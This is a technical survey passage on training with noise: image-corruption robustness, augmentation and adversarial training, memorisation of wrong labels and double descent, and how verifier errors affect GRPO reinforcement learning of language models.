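The frequency account explains fog less well. If frequency were all that mattered, training on low-frequency noise would protect against it. Yin and colleagues created random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Training on this noise made the network less sensitive to low-frequency waves, but lowered its accuracy on the mildest fog from 96.1% to 90.9%, and on the densest from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than low frequencies, which carry most of the content of a photograph.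 *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that such noise destroys the statistics of natural images.

### Mixed augmentations and their resemblance to the test

Training on a more varied set of disturbances can avoid much of this trade-off. AutoAugment is a learned mixture of image operations that its designers tuned for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations because these also occur in the test. The remaining mixture still improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions and slightly improved it on clean images, with a small loss on pixelated images.

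Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues designed another mixture, AugMix (2020), specifically for robustness. It applies several short chains of random operations, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colour levels, to copies of a photograph. It then averages the results with random weights and blends the average with the original. An extra term in the loss penalises the network for giving different answers to the original and its altered versions. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) singles out AugMix among methods whose operations cover low, middle and high frequencies.

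These mixtures may work partly because they resemble the test corruptions. In 2021, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie measured how close augmented training images were to corrupted test images in a space of visual features, and found that closer augmentations gave better accuracy. They also built new tests from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, and several well-known augmentation methods did markedly worse on them.

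Another experiment by Yin and colleagues fits this finding. They trained networks on all available CIFAR-10-C corruptions except one and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy improved in 12 of 13 cases. It rose by 36 points on impulse noise, where the training corruptions included two other kinds of noise, but by less than one point on fog. However, the ordinary network already did well on fog, so there was less room for improvement.

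### Comparing many kinds of noise

In *Navigating Noise*, Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) compared noise added in seven places, including the inputs, the labels, the network's internal signals and its weights. The tasks were classifying images, estimating a number from an image (such as a person's age), and making predictions from tables of measurements and from text. They tuned each noise method over 50 trials, then retrained the best setting with three random seeds.

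The experiments measured calibration as well as accuracy. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a network is 90% confident in a group of answers and 80% of them are correct, that group has an error of 10 percentage points.

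Almost every kind of noise improved accuracy in image classification. The best methods were AugMix, random crops and flips, and Dropout, which switches off random units during training. On CIFAR-10, AugMix and random crops and flips roughly halved the number of mistakes. They also cut the calibration error on ordinary test images by between half and two thirds. MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels, improved accuracy on both ordinary and corrupted images, but improved calibration only on corrupted ones.

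For image classification, methods that ranked high on ordinary test images usually ranked high on corrupted ones too. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the average agreement was 0.86 for accuracy but 0.50 for calibration error. A method chosen for its accuracy on clean images is therefore likely to remain a good choice under corruption, but its calibration needs separate testing.

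The best method depended on the type of data. Dropout worked best overall for text, and Gaussian noise, particularly on the weights, was among the best for predicting numbers from tables. Combining the two best methods for each type of task gave better average rankings than combining the best three, and tuning the combination with the same 50 trials did not help further. Rankings show which method did better, but not by how much. The image baseline lacked random crops and flips, which are part of most training recipes, so the gains over an ordinary recipe would be smaller.

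Ferianc and colleagues also tested whether AugMix helps only because it resembles the test corruptions. They took networks trained on photographs from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and tested them on black-and-white sketches of the same classes. AugMix ranked about as well on the sketches as on the corrupted photographs. Resemblance can increase the benefit, as Mintun and colleagues found, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

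### Adversarial training

Random noise rarely moves an image in the direction that would harm the network most. Adversarial training looks for that direction. Its objective, which Madry and colleagues made standard in 2018, has a maximum inside a minimum:

minimise over the weights: average over examples of [largest loss(f(x + δ), y) with δ no larger than ε]

For each batch, the procedure first changes the images in several small steps that increase the loss, keeping the total change within ε. It then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images. It searches for new changes at every batch because the most harmful change depends on the current weights.

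Adversarial changes to a network's inputs can affect its output far more than random noise of the same size. In a linear model with 10,000 inputs, each with weight 0.01, random changes of +ε or −ε to every input largely cancel, and the output typically changes by ε. An attacker who gives every change the same sign shifts the output by 100ε. To resist such attacks, a network has to give up cues that are useful on clean images but that a small change can reverse. This is one reason adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, which fell from 96.3% to 87.3% in experiments by Yin and colleagues.

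Adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 77.3% to 81.0%, but it also worsened the mean corruption error (mCE) from 100 to 108. Both can happen because the mCE averages the ratios of the network's error to an ordinary network's error on each type of corruption. On shot noise, the error fell from 32.3% to 17.3%, a ratio of 0.53. On images with changed brightness, it rose from 5.1% to 13.0%, a ratio of 2.55. The rise on brightness is only half as large in percentage points as the fall on shot noise, but it affects the mCE much more. Which measure is better for choosing a training method depends on how the network will be used.

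Adversarial training can also change which cues a network relies on. A spurious feature is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not in shifted data. In Waterbirds, a standard data set, most water birds appear in front of water, so a network can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi found in 2022 that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, show that the effect depends on the type of attack and the data.

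Their model has a core feature, which always agrees with the label, and a spurious feature, which agrees with it in a share ζ of the training examples but only half of the test examples. They train a linear classifier on clean data, use it to perturb the data, and then train a second classifier on the result. An attack that may change every input by up to ε can reduce reliance on the spurious feature when ζ is moderate. When ζ is high, it can do so only if the core feature is easier to learn. An attack that limits the total length of the change generally does not help, and both attacks can do harm when ζ is high and the spurious feature is easy to learn.

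The average strengths of the two features help explain these results. Suppose both features have strength 1 and ζ = 0.75. The spurious feature agrees with the label three quarters of the time, so its average strength in the label's direction is 0.5, compared with 1 for the core feature. Subtracting 0.1 from each leaves 0.9 for the core feature and 0.4 for the spurious one. The spurious feature has lost a larger share of its strength, so the new classifier relies on it less. If the spurious feature instead has strength 2 and ζ = 0.95, its average is 1.8. Subtracting 0.1 from each then leaves 0.9 and 1.7, and the core feature has lost the larger share. An attack with a limited total length concentrates on the inputs with the largest weights, which in this model takes a larger share from the core feature.

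Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern with standard adversarial training, but only for linear classifiers on artificial data with two features. They did not test photographs, where it is hard to measure how easy each feature is to learn.

### When a training penalty covers the shift

Rajput (2026), in *The Matching Principle*, states that a penalty on sensitivity protects against a shift if it acts on every direction in which the input will change. This general condition applies to changes that leave the correct answer the same. Rajput describes both these changes and the training penalty by their directions and their average strength in each direction.

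The theorem is about drift, the average squared change in a linear model's output caused by the shift. Strengthening the penalty without limit is certain to reduce drift to zero only if the penalty covers the shift. For example, a model might have weights (0.8, 0.6) and face a shift that changes only the second input, with variance 1. Rajput's formula divides each weight by 1 + 2λp, where λ is the overall strength of the penalty and p is the share of it applied to that weight's input.

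| Penalty | Weights at λ = 1 | Drift at λ = 1 | Drift as λ grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| All on the second input | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.04 | 0 |
| Half on each input | (0.40, 0.30) | 0.09 | 0 |
| All on the first input | (0.27, 0.60) | 0.36 | 0.36 |

When the shift is unknown, Rajput recommends spreading the penalty evenly so that it covers every direction, for instance by adding Gaussian noise to the inputs. The table shows that an even penalty also shrinks the useful first weight, and that both weights approach zero as λ grows. A model whose weights are all zero has no drift but makes no useful predictions. The theorem therefore guarantees stability rather than accuracy, and Rajput warns that too strong a penalty can reduce clean accuracy.

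In the fog experiment of Yin and colleagues, the network likewise became less sensitive to low frequencies, but its accuracy on fog fell. Covering the right frequencies is therefore not enough to make a deep network accurate under a real corruption. This result is consistent with the theorem, which assumes a linear model and changes that do not depend on the image.

Rajput's experiments with deep networks support the more modest claim that reducing a network's sensitivity to noise can improve its results. On small pictures of clothing with strong noise in 16 known directions, an ordinary network scored 39.9%. Removing the network's sensitivity to those directions raised the score to 75.8%, while spreading the reduction evenly gave 65.5% and targeting the wrong directions gave 44.1%. The targeted method relied on knowing the directions in advance, which is rarely possible in practice. Across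 seven areas of application, some form of penalty improved all 15 main measurements over training without one, including a rise from 82.9% to 87.2% on ImageNet-C at medium severity. However, the form of the penalty varied between tests, so these results do not establish that an even penalty is a good default everywhere.

On CIFAR-10, neither adversarial training nor training with a penalty matched to the shift did better on every test. The network trained with the penalty scored 81.0% on clean images and 73.8% on images with Gaussian noise, compared with 64.7% and 62.2% for the adversarially trained network. Under a deliberate attack, the adversarially trained network scored 44.6% and the network trained with the penalty scored 16.6%.

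### Large pretrained vision models

Many current vision models are trained on large collections of web images, which include blurred, grainy and heavily compressed pictures. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean only that a model has seen similar corruptions before. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found close matches for ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION, a widely used web collection. They designed six artificial distortions that should be rare on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles of other pictures or covering it with unrelated image patches.

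They tested 58 vision models on the new distortions, using 16 broad classes. One large model, trained on about two billion web images and then on ImageNet, scored 99.8% on clean photographs but 45.2% on the tiled images and 24.6% on those covered with patches. Further training on photographs with all six distortions raised its average across them from 57.2% to 87.7%, while its clean accuracy fell only to 99.2%. Most of the distorted images therefore still contained enough information to identify the object. This is a milder form of the weakness that Geirhos and colleagues found, since the model was well above chance before it had seen the distortions. Because the extra training covered all six at once, the result doesn't show whether training on five would help with the sixth.

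People no longer have a general advantage in such tests. In laboratory sessions with 19 participants, the best models matched or exceeded the best person on most of the distortions, but people did better on the strongest version of one that breaks the image into bent vertical lines. Li, Klein and colleagues see this as a sign of real progress on unfamiliar inputs. The models still make different mistakes from people, so human performance is a poor guide to which new distortions will cause a model to fail. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) had already noted this difference for earlier robust networks.

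## Wrong labels that stay in the training set

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how far networks can memorise label noise that stays fixed throughout training. They replaced all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels with labels drawn at random from the ten classes, and trained standard image classifiers with unchanged settings. A small Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random labels but 9.8% on test images, no better than guessing. A larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of 1.28 million random ImageNet labels, drawn from 1,000 classes. Training took longer than with the true labels, but only by a small constant factor.

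Large networks have more than enough weights to fit wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. Their construction projects each input to a single number, sorts these numbers, and gives each one a ReLU unit with a threshold just below it. The first unit's outgoing weight is set to give the first input the required output. The second unit is zero for the first input, so its weight can correct the second output without changing the first, and the remaining weights are set in the same way. For CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, about 102,000 weights are enough, while the small Inception network has 1.65 million.

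These results were a problem for the standard theory of generalisation, whose guarantees of a small gap between training and test error apply to model families too limited to fit random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that if the networks could represent only simple functions, they would have had high training error on random labels as well as high test error. Yet the small Inception network scored 89% on test images after training on the true labels, and still 86% without random cropping or weight decay. Its accuracy must therefore depend on the data and on which of the many perfect fits training finds.

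When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks again fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

### When correct labels are in the minority

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues seem to contradict this. They kept every correctly labelled image and added many copies with random labels. Test accuracy on clean labels stayed high even when most of the training labels were wrong.

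| Data set | Random labels per correct one | Labels that are right | Labels in each wrong class | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits, 10 classes) | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70% (true class among the top five answers) |

The true label was rare in these data sets, but it was still more common than any other single label. Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong and the errors spread evenly over the other c − 1 classes. The true label remains the most common one as long as

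1 − e > e/(c − 1), or equivalently e < (c − 1)/c

If errors are spread evenly over ten classes, the correct label remains the most common one until 90% of the labels are wrong. The limit falls to 50% if there are only two classes, or if all the errors for a class go to the same wrong class. Rolnick and colleagues varied how evenly the errors were spread on MNIST, with 20 random labels for every correct one. Accuracy stayed close to what it was with evenly spread errors until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one.

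Counting labels as votes shows why such data sets have to be large. Suppose a class has n correct labels, and each comes with r random labels from ten classes. The true class leads any other class by n votes on average, while chance typically moves this lead by √(0.2rn). With r = 100 and n = 20, the average lead and the chance variation are both 20, so another class can easily get more votes. With n = 2,000, the lead is 2,000 and the chance variation is 200. To keep the lead equally large relative to the chance variation, n must grow in proportion to r. Rolnick and colleagues found slightly faster growth in practice. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, they needed about 2,000 correct labels with 10 random labels for each, and about 10,000 with 50.

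The vote count does not explain why the networks failed to memorise the wrong labels. One reason is that most of these labels belonged to repeated copies of the same images. No function can give one image several different labels, so the best possible fit gives each label a probability equal to its frequency, and the true label gets the highest probability. Repetition cannot be the only reason, because in a test with 2,500 correct MNIST labels, the results were essentially the same when the wrong labels belonged to different images.

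The number of correct labels also matters. Zhang and colleagues replaced correct labels with random ones, so adding noise left fewer correct examples. Rolnick and colleagues instead kept the number of correct examples fixed. They also found that larger batches made training more robust, probably because the effects of random labels within a batch roughly cancel out. They stress that clean labels always gave better results than noisy ones for the same amount of data.

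Wrong labels lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 most when the extra mislabelled images also came from CIFAR-10. Extra images from CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 other classes, lowered it about half as much, and images of random noise with random labels did not lower it.

### What a memorising network predicts

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019) argue in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* that a network with enough capacity reproduces the errors in its training labels. For example, if 40% of the cat pictures in the training set are labelled as something else, the network will misclassify about 40% of new cat pictures. They support this claim with experiments but do not derive it from how networks learn.

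Such errors can arise, for example, in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. If 20% of the labels are wrong, so are 20% of its answers, even when the most similar image always shows the right kind of object. Taking a majority vote among several neighbours removes most of these errors. With two classes and neighbours that all truly belong to the right class, a vote among 5 is wrong 5.8% of the time and a vote among 15 only 0.4%.

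The claim leads to a formula for accuracy on a test set whose labels contain the same kind of noise. The network agrees with a noisy label if both are right, or if both are wrong in the same way. For errors spread evenly over the other classes, the probability of agreement is

(1 − e)² + e²/(c − 1)

With e = 0.4 and c = 10, this is 0.36 + 0.16/9, or about 0.38. A network that has learned the most common label for each kind of image does much better with the same training data:

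| Network | Accuracy on clean test labels | Accuracy on noisy test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the true label | 100% | 60% |
| Reproduces the label errors | 60% | 38% |

To check the formula, Chen and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on half of a noisy CIFAR-10 and tested it on the other half. The measured accuracies were close to the predicted curve, though sometimes slightly below it. With 70% of the labels wrong, the network fitted only 58% of its training labels, because random crops and flips kept changing the images. Its mistakes on new images still had nearly the same distribution as the label errors, so it did not need to fit the labels exactly.

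This behaviour also makes it possible to find wrong labels. One can train a network on half of the data, then keep the examples in the other half whose labels match its predictions. At e = 0.4, the formula implies that this keeps 60% of the correctly labelled examples and that only 4.7% of the selected labels are wrong. Chen and colleagues repeated the selection several times and then trained mainly on the selected examples. With half of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, their method reached 84.8% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 82.1% for the best of five earlier methods. The advantage was smaller when they trained on web images with naturally occurring label errors. On the ImageNet validation set, their method scored 61.6% and the best earlier method scored 61.5%.

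### Early learning and early stopping

Networks usually learn the correct pattern before they memorise the errors. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, randomised 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels and measured accuracy against the original labels during training. This accuracy peaked at about 80%, although only 60% of the labels were untouched. It then fell as the network fitted nearly all of the noisy labels.

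A linear model shows one reason why networks fit correct labels before wrong ones. Gradient descent fits each pattern in the inputs at a speed proportional to the pattern's variance. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model fits 99.5% of a pattern with variance 1 in 50 steps, but only 5% of a pattern with variance 0.01. It needs about 5,000 steps to fit 99% of the second pattern. Correct labels agree across many similar images, so they tend to follow high-variance patterns. Random errors differ between similar images, so the model has to use low-variance patterns to fit them.

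Early stopping uses this order by ending training before the network has memorised the errors. Huang and colleagues compared it with their own method, which gradually replaces the given labels with the network's predictions. After 60 passes through the data, the method sets the training target on each pass to 90% of the old target plus 10% of the current prediction. It also gives less weight to examples for which no class has a high probability.

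| CIFAR-10 labels redrawn at random | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy with early stopping | 85.6% | 81.8% | 76.4% | 61.0% |
| Test accuracy with self-adaptive training | 94.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% | 78.6% |

Early stopping also prevents the network from learning correct examples that are unusual or difficult. Rolnick and colleagues note that data-cleaning methods have a similar problem, because it is hard to tell a mislabelled example from a difficult one.

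Deciding when to stop training requires labelled examples that the network has not trained on. Some of these labels can be wrong, provided the errors are random and evenly spread across the other classes. If there are c classes and a fraction e of the labels is wrong, a network with clean accuracy a has an expected accuracy of a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e/(c − 1) on the noisy labels. At e = 0.4 and c = 10, an increase in clean accuracy from 60% to 80% raises the noisy score from 38% to 49%, so the better network still scores higher. The noisy score is less reliable for comparing networks if the label errors resemble the network's own mistakes, for example if annotators and the network both confuse wolves with huskies.

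### Double descent

The harm from fixed wrong labels also depends on the size of the network and can be worst at intermediate sizes. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) showed in *Deep Double Descent* that, on a variety of tasks, test performance can get worse and then improve again as networks grow or train for longer. This pattern is called double descent because test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, where a model is just able to fit all its training data.

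Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Take n training examples with D inputs each, where the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1 and the label noise has variance 1. If several sets of weights fit perfectly, choose the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is what gradient descent finds when it starts from zero. The expected test error due to label noise is then

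D/(n − D − 1) if D < n − 1, and n/(D − n − 1) if D > n + 1

For 100 examples, this gives:

| Number of weights D | 50 | 90 | 98 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error due to label noise | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

When the number of weights, D, equals the number of examples, n, only one set of weights fits the labels exactly, and they are often huge. When D is just above n, infinitely many sets fit perfectly, but even the smallest weights that do so are usually large. When D is much larger than n, there is a much wider choice of perfect fits, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly over many inputs. A larger D is not always better, though, because test error also includes whatever part of the true rule the model hasn't learned.

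The formula also explains how more data can make a model worse. With 110 weights, going from 50 to 100 examples raises the error due to noise from 0.8 to 11, because the extra examples move the model closer to the threshold. The journal version of *Deep double descent* reports that even four times as much training data can lower a network's test performance.

More label noise makes the peak higher. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found that the peak rose each time the share of randomised CIFAR-10 training labels increased, from 0% to 10% to 20%. The peak also moved towards larger networks, since noisier labels are harder to fit. Huang and colleagues saw a clear peak with 15% of the labels randomised, but not when they used self-adaptive training, which avoids fitting the wrong labels.

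It is less clear whether double descent requires wrong labels. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found it on CIFAR-100 without added noise and concluded that it is tied to the complexity of the data set. However, standard data sets contain some wrong labels even without added noise, as *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) points out for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

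Very large models escape the peak, but they may still suffer from the wrong labels they fit. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by their test error as the number of noisy training examples grows without limit:

- **Benign:** the error approaches the lowest possible value, as if the noise did no harm.
- **Tempered:** the error settles above the lowest possible value, but remains better than guessing.
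- **Catastrophic:** a classifier becomes no better than guessing, and the squared error of a numerical prediction grows without limit.

Kernel regression predicts a weighted combination of the training labels, with weights that depend on how similar the new input is to each training input. The similarity measure is called the kernel, and it affects whether overfitting is benign, tempered or catastrophic. With the Laplace kernel, a common choice, fitting noisy labels perfectly leads to tempered overfitting. If the inputs have dimension d and the label noise has variance σ², the excess error approaches σ²/d, which is 10% of the noise variance for ten-dimensional inputs. A Gaussian kernel gives catastrophic overfitting, but adding a fixed ridge penalty makes the result benign. These results rely on approximations from statistical physics that lack a full proof, although simulations agreed with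 the calculations.

In experiments, Mallinar and colleagues trained neural networks to distinguish animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 until the networks fitted every label, including the flipped ones. More training data did not reduce the test error to zero. In their classification experiments, each additional percentage point of flipped labels eventually added about one point of error on clean test labels. This matches Chen and colleagues' claim that a memorising network reproduces the label errors. The results were close to benign when training was stopped early. On photographs of house numbers, the test error of networks trained this way approached zero as the data set grew, even with many flipped labels.

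Mathematical proofs of benign overfitting do not contradict these experiments. Many of the proofs assume that the number of input dimensions is larger than the number of examples or grows with it, whereas Mallinar and colleagues kept the dimension fixed and added examples. Their data sets were at most moderate in size, so the results may not hold for much larger networks and data sets.

### Accuracy on the wrong line

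Tempered overfitting describes error on test data from the training distribution. Memorised errors can do more damage when the distribution shifts. Models with higher accuracy on the training distribution (ID) usually also have higher accuracy on a shifted one (OOD), and Sanyal and colleagues examined when memorised errors reverse this relation.

Their first experiment used Colored MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits described earlier in which a digit's colour is a spurious feature. Colour and label were linked in 35% of the images in one part of the training data and 70% in another, but in only 10% of the OOD test images. Among networks of different widths, those with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few labels were wrong, but lower OOD accuracy when many were wrong.

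The second experiment used satellite images with five kinds of labels, such as the type of building or site. In 90% of the training images, the label matched a particular region of the world, so a network could use the region as a shortcut. The OOD test images came from a later period. Sanyal and colleagues trained about 400 models, starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet, and varied their design, width and training settings.

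| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | Exact | Positive |
| 50% label noise | Exact | Negative |
| 50% label noise | Not exact, because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller width | Positive, but weaker than without noise |

When the researchers removed the link between region and label but kept the noise, the correlation was close to zero. In these data, the negative correlation depended on both the wrong labels and the spurious feature. With both present, a team that chose the interpolating model with the best ID accuracy would tend to get one that did worse on the later images.

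Sanyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a theorem about linear classifiers. Some inputs, the signal features, determine the correct answer. The others, the nuisance features, are irrelevant to it, and the shift changes only these. The shift would therefore not affect a classifier that used only signal features. However, a classifier needs nuisance features to fit a wrong label when the mislabelled example has the same signal features as correctly labelled ones.

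The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the shift changes a correct answer into a wrong one. The bound is high when the classifier puts substantial weight on many nuisance features, the shift on average moves them against those weights, and the original score is not too far from the decision boundary. Suppose a correctly classified image has a score of 1 and the answer changes when the score drops below 0. If each nuisance feature has weight 0.1 and the shift moves it by 0.25 in the harmful direction, 20 such features lower the score by 0.5 and the answer stays correct, while 50 lower it by 1.25 and make the answer wrong.

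More data can make this worse if the share of wrong labels stays the same. With 20% wrong labels, increasing a data set from 300 to 3,000 examples raises the number of errors from 60 to 600. To fit more errors, the classifier uses more nuisance features and gives them larger weights, which lowers OOD accuracy. ID accuracy still rises because the additional correct labels improve the classifier's estimate of the signal. Sanyal and colleagues observed this in simulations with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features. Without label noise, more data improved both accuracies.

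The simulations use an unusually harmful shift. For each trained classifier, the researchers moved almost every nuisance feature in the direction opposite to its learned weight. A natural shift does not depend on the classifier's weights. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel, and 50 features would typically move the score in the example by about 0.18 instead of 1.25. When the simulated shift opposed the weights less closely, the relation between ID and OOD accuracy became more positive. The main theorem also needs many large nuisance weights, but the proof about label noise guarantees only one. The satellite experiment is stronger evidence that the reversal can occur in practice, because its test images were not chosen to harm particular models, but it used a very high rate of label noise.

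### Wrong labels in pretraining

Many models are trained on a large data set and then fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on a smaller one. Wrong labels in the first data set can affect the later task even if the second data set's labels are correct. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) examined the extreme case of networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with entirely random labels and then fine-tuned on different images. The first stage could help or harm the second, depending on the training settings. It can help because the first layers adapt to the main patterns of variation in the images, which do not depend on the labels.

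Milder noise in the first data set might also improve accuracy on data from the later task's own distribution but reduce accuracy on shifted data. A developer who tested only on data from the task's own distribution would miss the loss.

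## Wrong rewards in the reinforcement learning of language models

In reinforcement learning, a language model learns from answers it wrote itself, whereas a classifier trained on wrong labels has to fit answers that someone else supplied. The damage from wrong rewards therefore depends on what the model tends to write, as well as on how often the rewards are wrong.

### How GRPO uses rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's answers. It compares the final answer to a maths problem with a reference answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. The method is cheap and does not need a person to judge each answer, and most open reasoning models now rely on it.

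A common algorithm for this training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16, and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

A training step makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. GRPO also limits, or clips, how much one step can change the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). Many developers add a KL penalty, which penalises large departures from the starting model.

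A checker can accept a wrong answer, called a false positive, or reject a correct one, called a false negative. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Gupta and Joshi review 58 studies of such errors. Checkers that compare answers by fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for example because of unexpected notation. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, one such checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as the checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. (Noise in a model's surroundings, such as an unreliable tool, is a different problem, because the reward for the final result can still be correct.)

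### Random errors

Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers 10% of the time and rejects correct ones 20% of the time, independently for each answer. The expected reward is then 0.1 for a wrong answer and 0.8 for a correct one. Correct answers still rank higher, but the gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.7. This gap is called J:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

The 0.1 that a wrong answer earns on average does not matter, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. The checker's errors also tend to average out over many answers, because they are independent from one answer to the next.

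When rewards are divided by their standard deviation, the loss of signal depends on the share of correct answers as well as on J. In a large group where half the answers are correct, the difference in average advantage between correct and wrong answers falls from 2 to 1.41, or to about 70%. If only 10% are correct, it falls from 3.33 to 1.86, or to 56%, because the errors increase the spread of the rewards. Random errors therefore weaken learning on hard questions more than would be expected from J alone.

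### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, one can adjust the rewards so that they are right on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose a backward correction for this purpose:

corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) / J

With the rates above, an accepted answer receives 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one receives −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. The average reward is (0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.1)/0.7 = 1 for a correct answer and (0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1)/0.7 = 0 for a wrong one. A perfect checker would give the same averages. However, the corrected rewards vary more. With error rates of 40% and 50%, J is 0.1 and the two possible rewards are 6 and −4, which can make training unstable.

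Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate. At a rate of 0.2, it gives accepted answers a weight of 0.2 and rejected answers a weight of −0.8. The weights average zero for correct answers (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0) and −0.7 for wrong ones. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, which makes correct ones more likely because the probabilities add up to one. Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck 10% of the rejected answers.

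Both corrections only shift and rescale the two possible rewards, so GRPO's usual normalisation would cancel them. Cai and colleagues therefore do not divide by the current group's standard deviation.

When rewards had random errors at rates of 10% and 20%, both corrections outperformed uncorrected training and nearly matched training with error-free rewards. In a harder test, the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats but 45% in others. The table shows the average score of a model with 1.5 billion weights on six maths tests.

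| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 20.3% |
| Uncorrected rewards | 17.6% |
| Backward correction | 31.2% |
| Forward correction | 31.9% |

These gains are larger than the theory suggests. Correct answers still passed more often than wrong ones in every format, so even uncorrected rewards should have pushed the model in the right direction. The corrected runs also changed how GRPO normalises rewards, which may account for part of the gain. With the natural errors of a rule-based checker, second opinions combined with the forward correction raised the average score by only 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models.

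Wrong rewards in maths training can also damage other abilities. A Llama model with 3 billion weights scored 73.9% on a test of school science questions before training and 43.9% after training with uncorrected noisy rewards. With the two corrections, it scored 73.8% and 74.2% respectively.

### The threshold at J = 0

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether checker errors only slow learning down or can also change where it ends. In the simplest version of their analysis, p is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer to a question. With large groups, small steps and no KL penalty, it changes at the rate

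−η × (J/s) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Every factor after the minus sign except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction of learning. If J is positive, wrong answers become steadily rarer. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and if J is negative, the model learns to give wrong answers. The rate is also zero when p = 1, because a model that never finds a correct answer gives the training nothing to reinforce.

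To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on 10,239 Python programming problems and flipped the checker's verdicts at random. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems. The table shows averages over five runs, after two passes through the data.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
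| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes at J = 0, as predicted, but the collapse at J = −0.1 is much faster than the equation implies. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may write longer answers. The scoring software gives zero to any answer over the length limit, so longer answers would add false negatives and make J more negative than intended.

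At J = 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones, possibly because it slows early learning more. When the model solves only 12.8% of problems, the equation gives an s of about 0.44 if all the errors are false positives and 0.19 if they are all false negatives, so learning should start more than twice as fast with false negatives.

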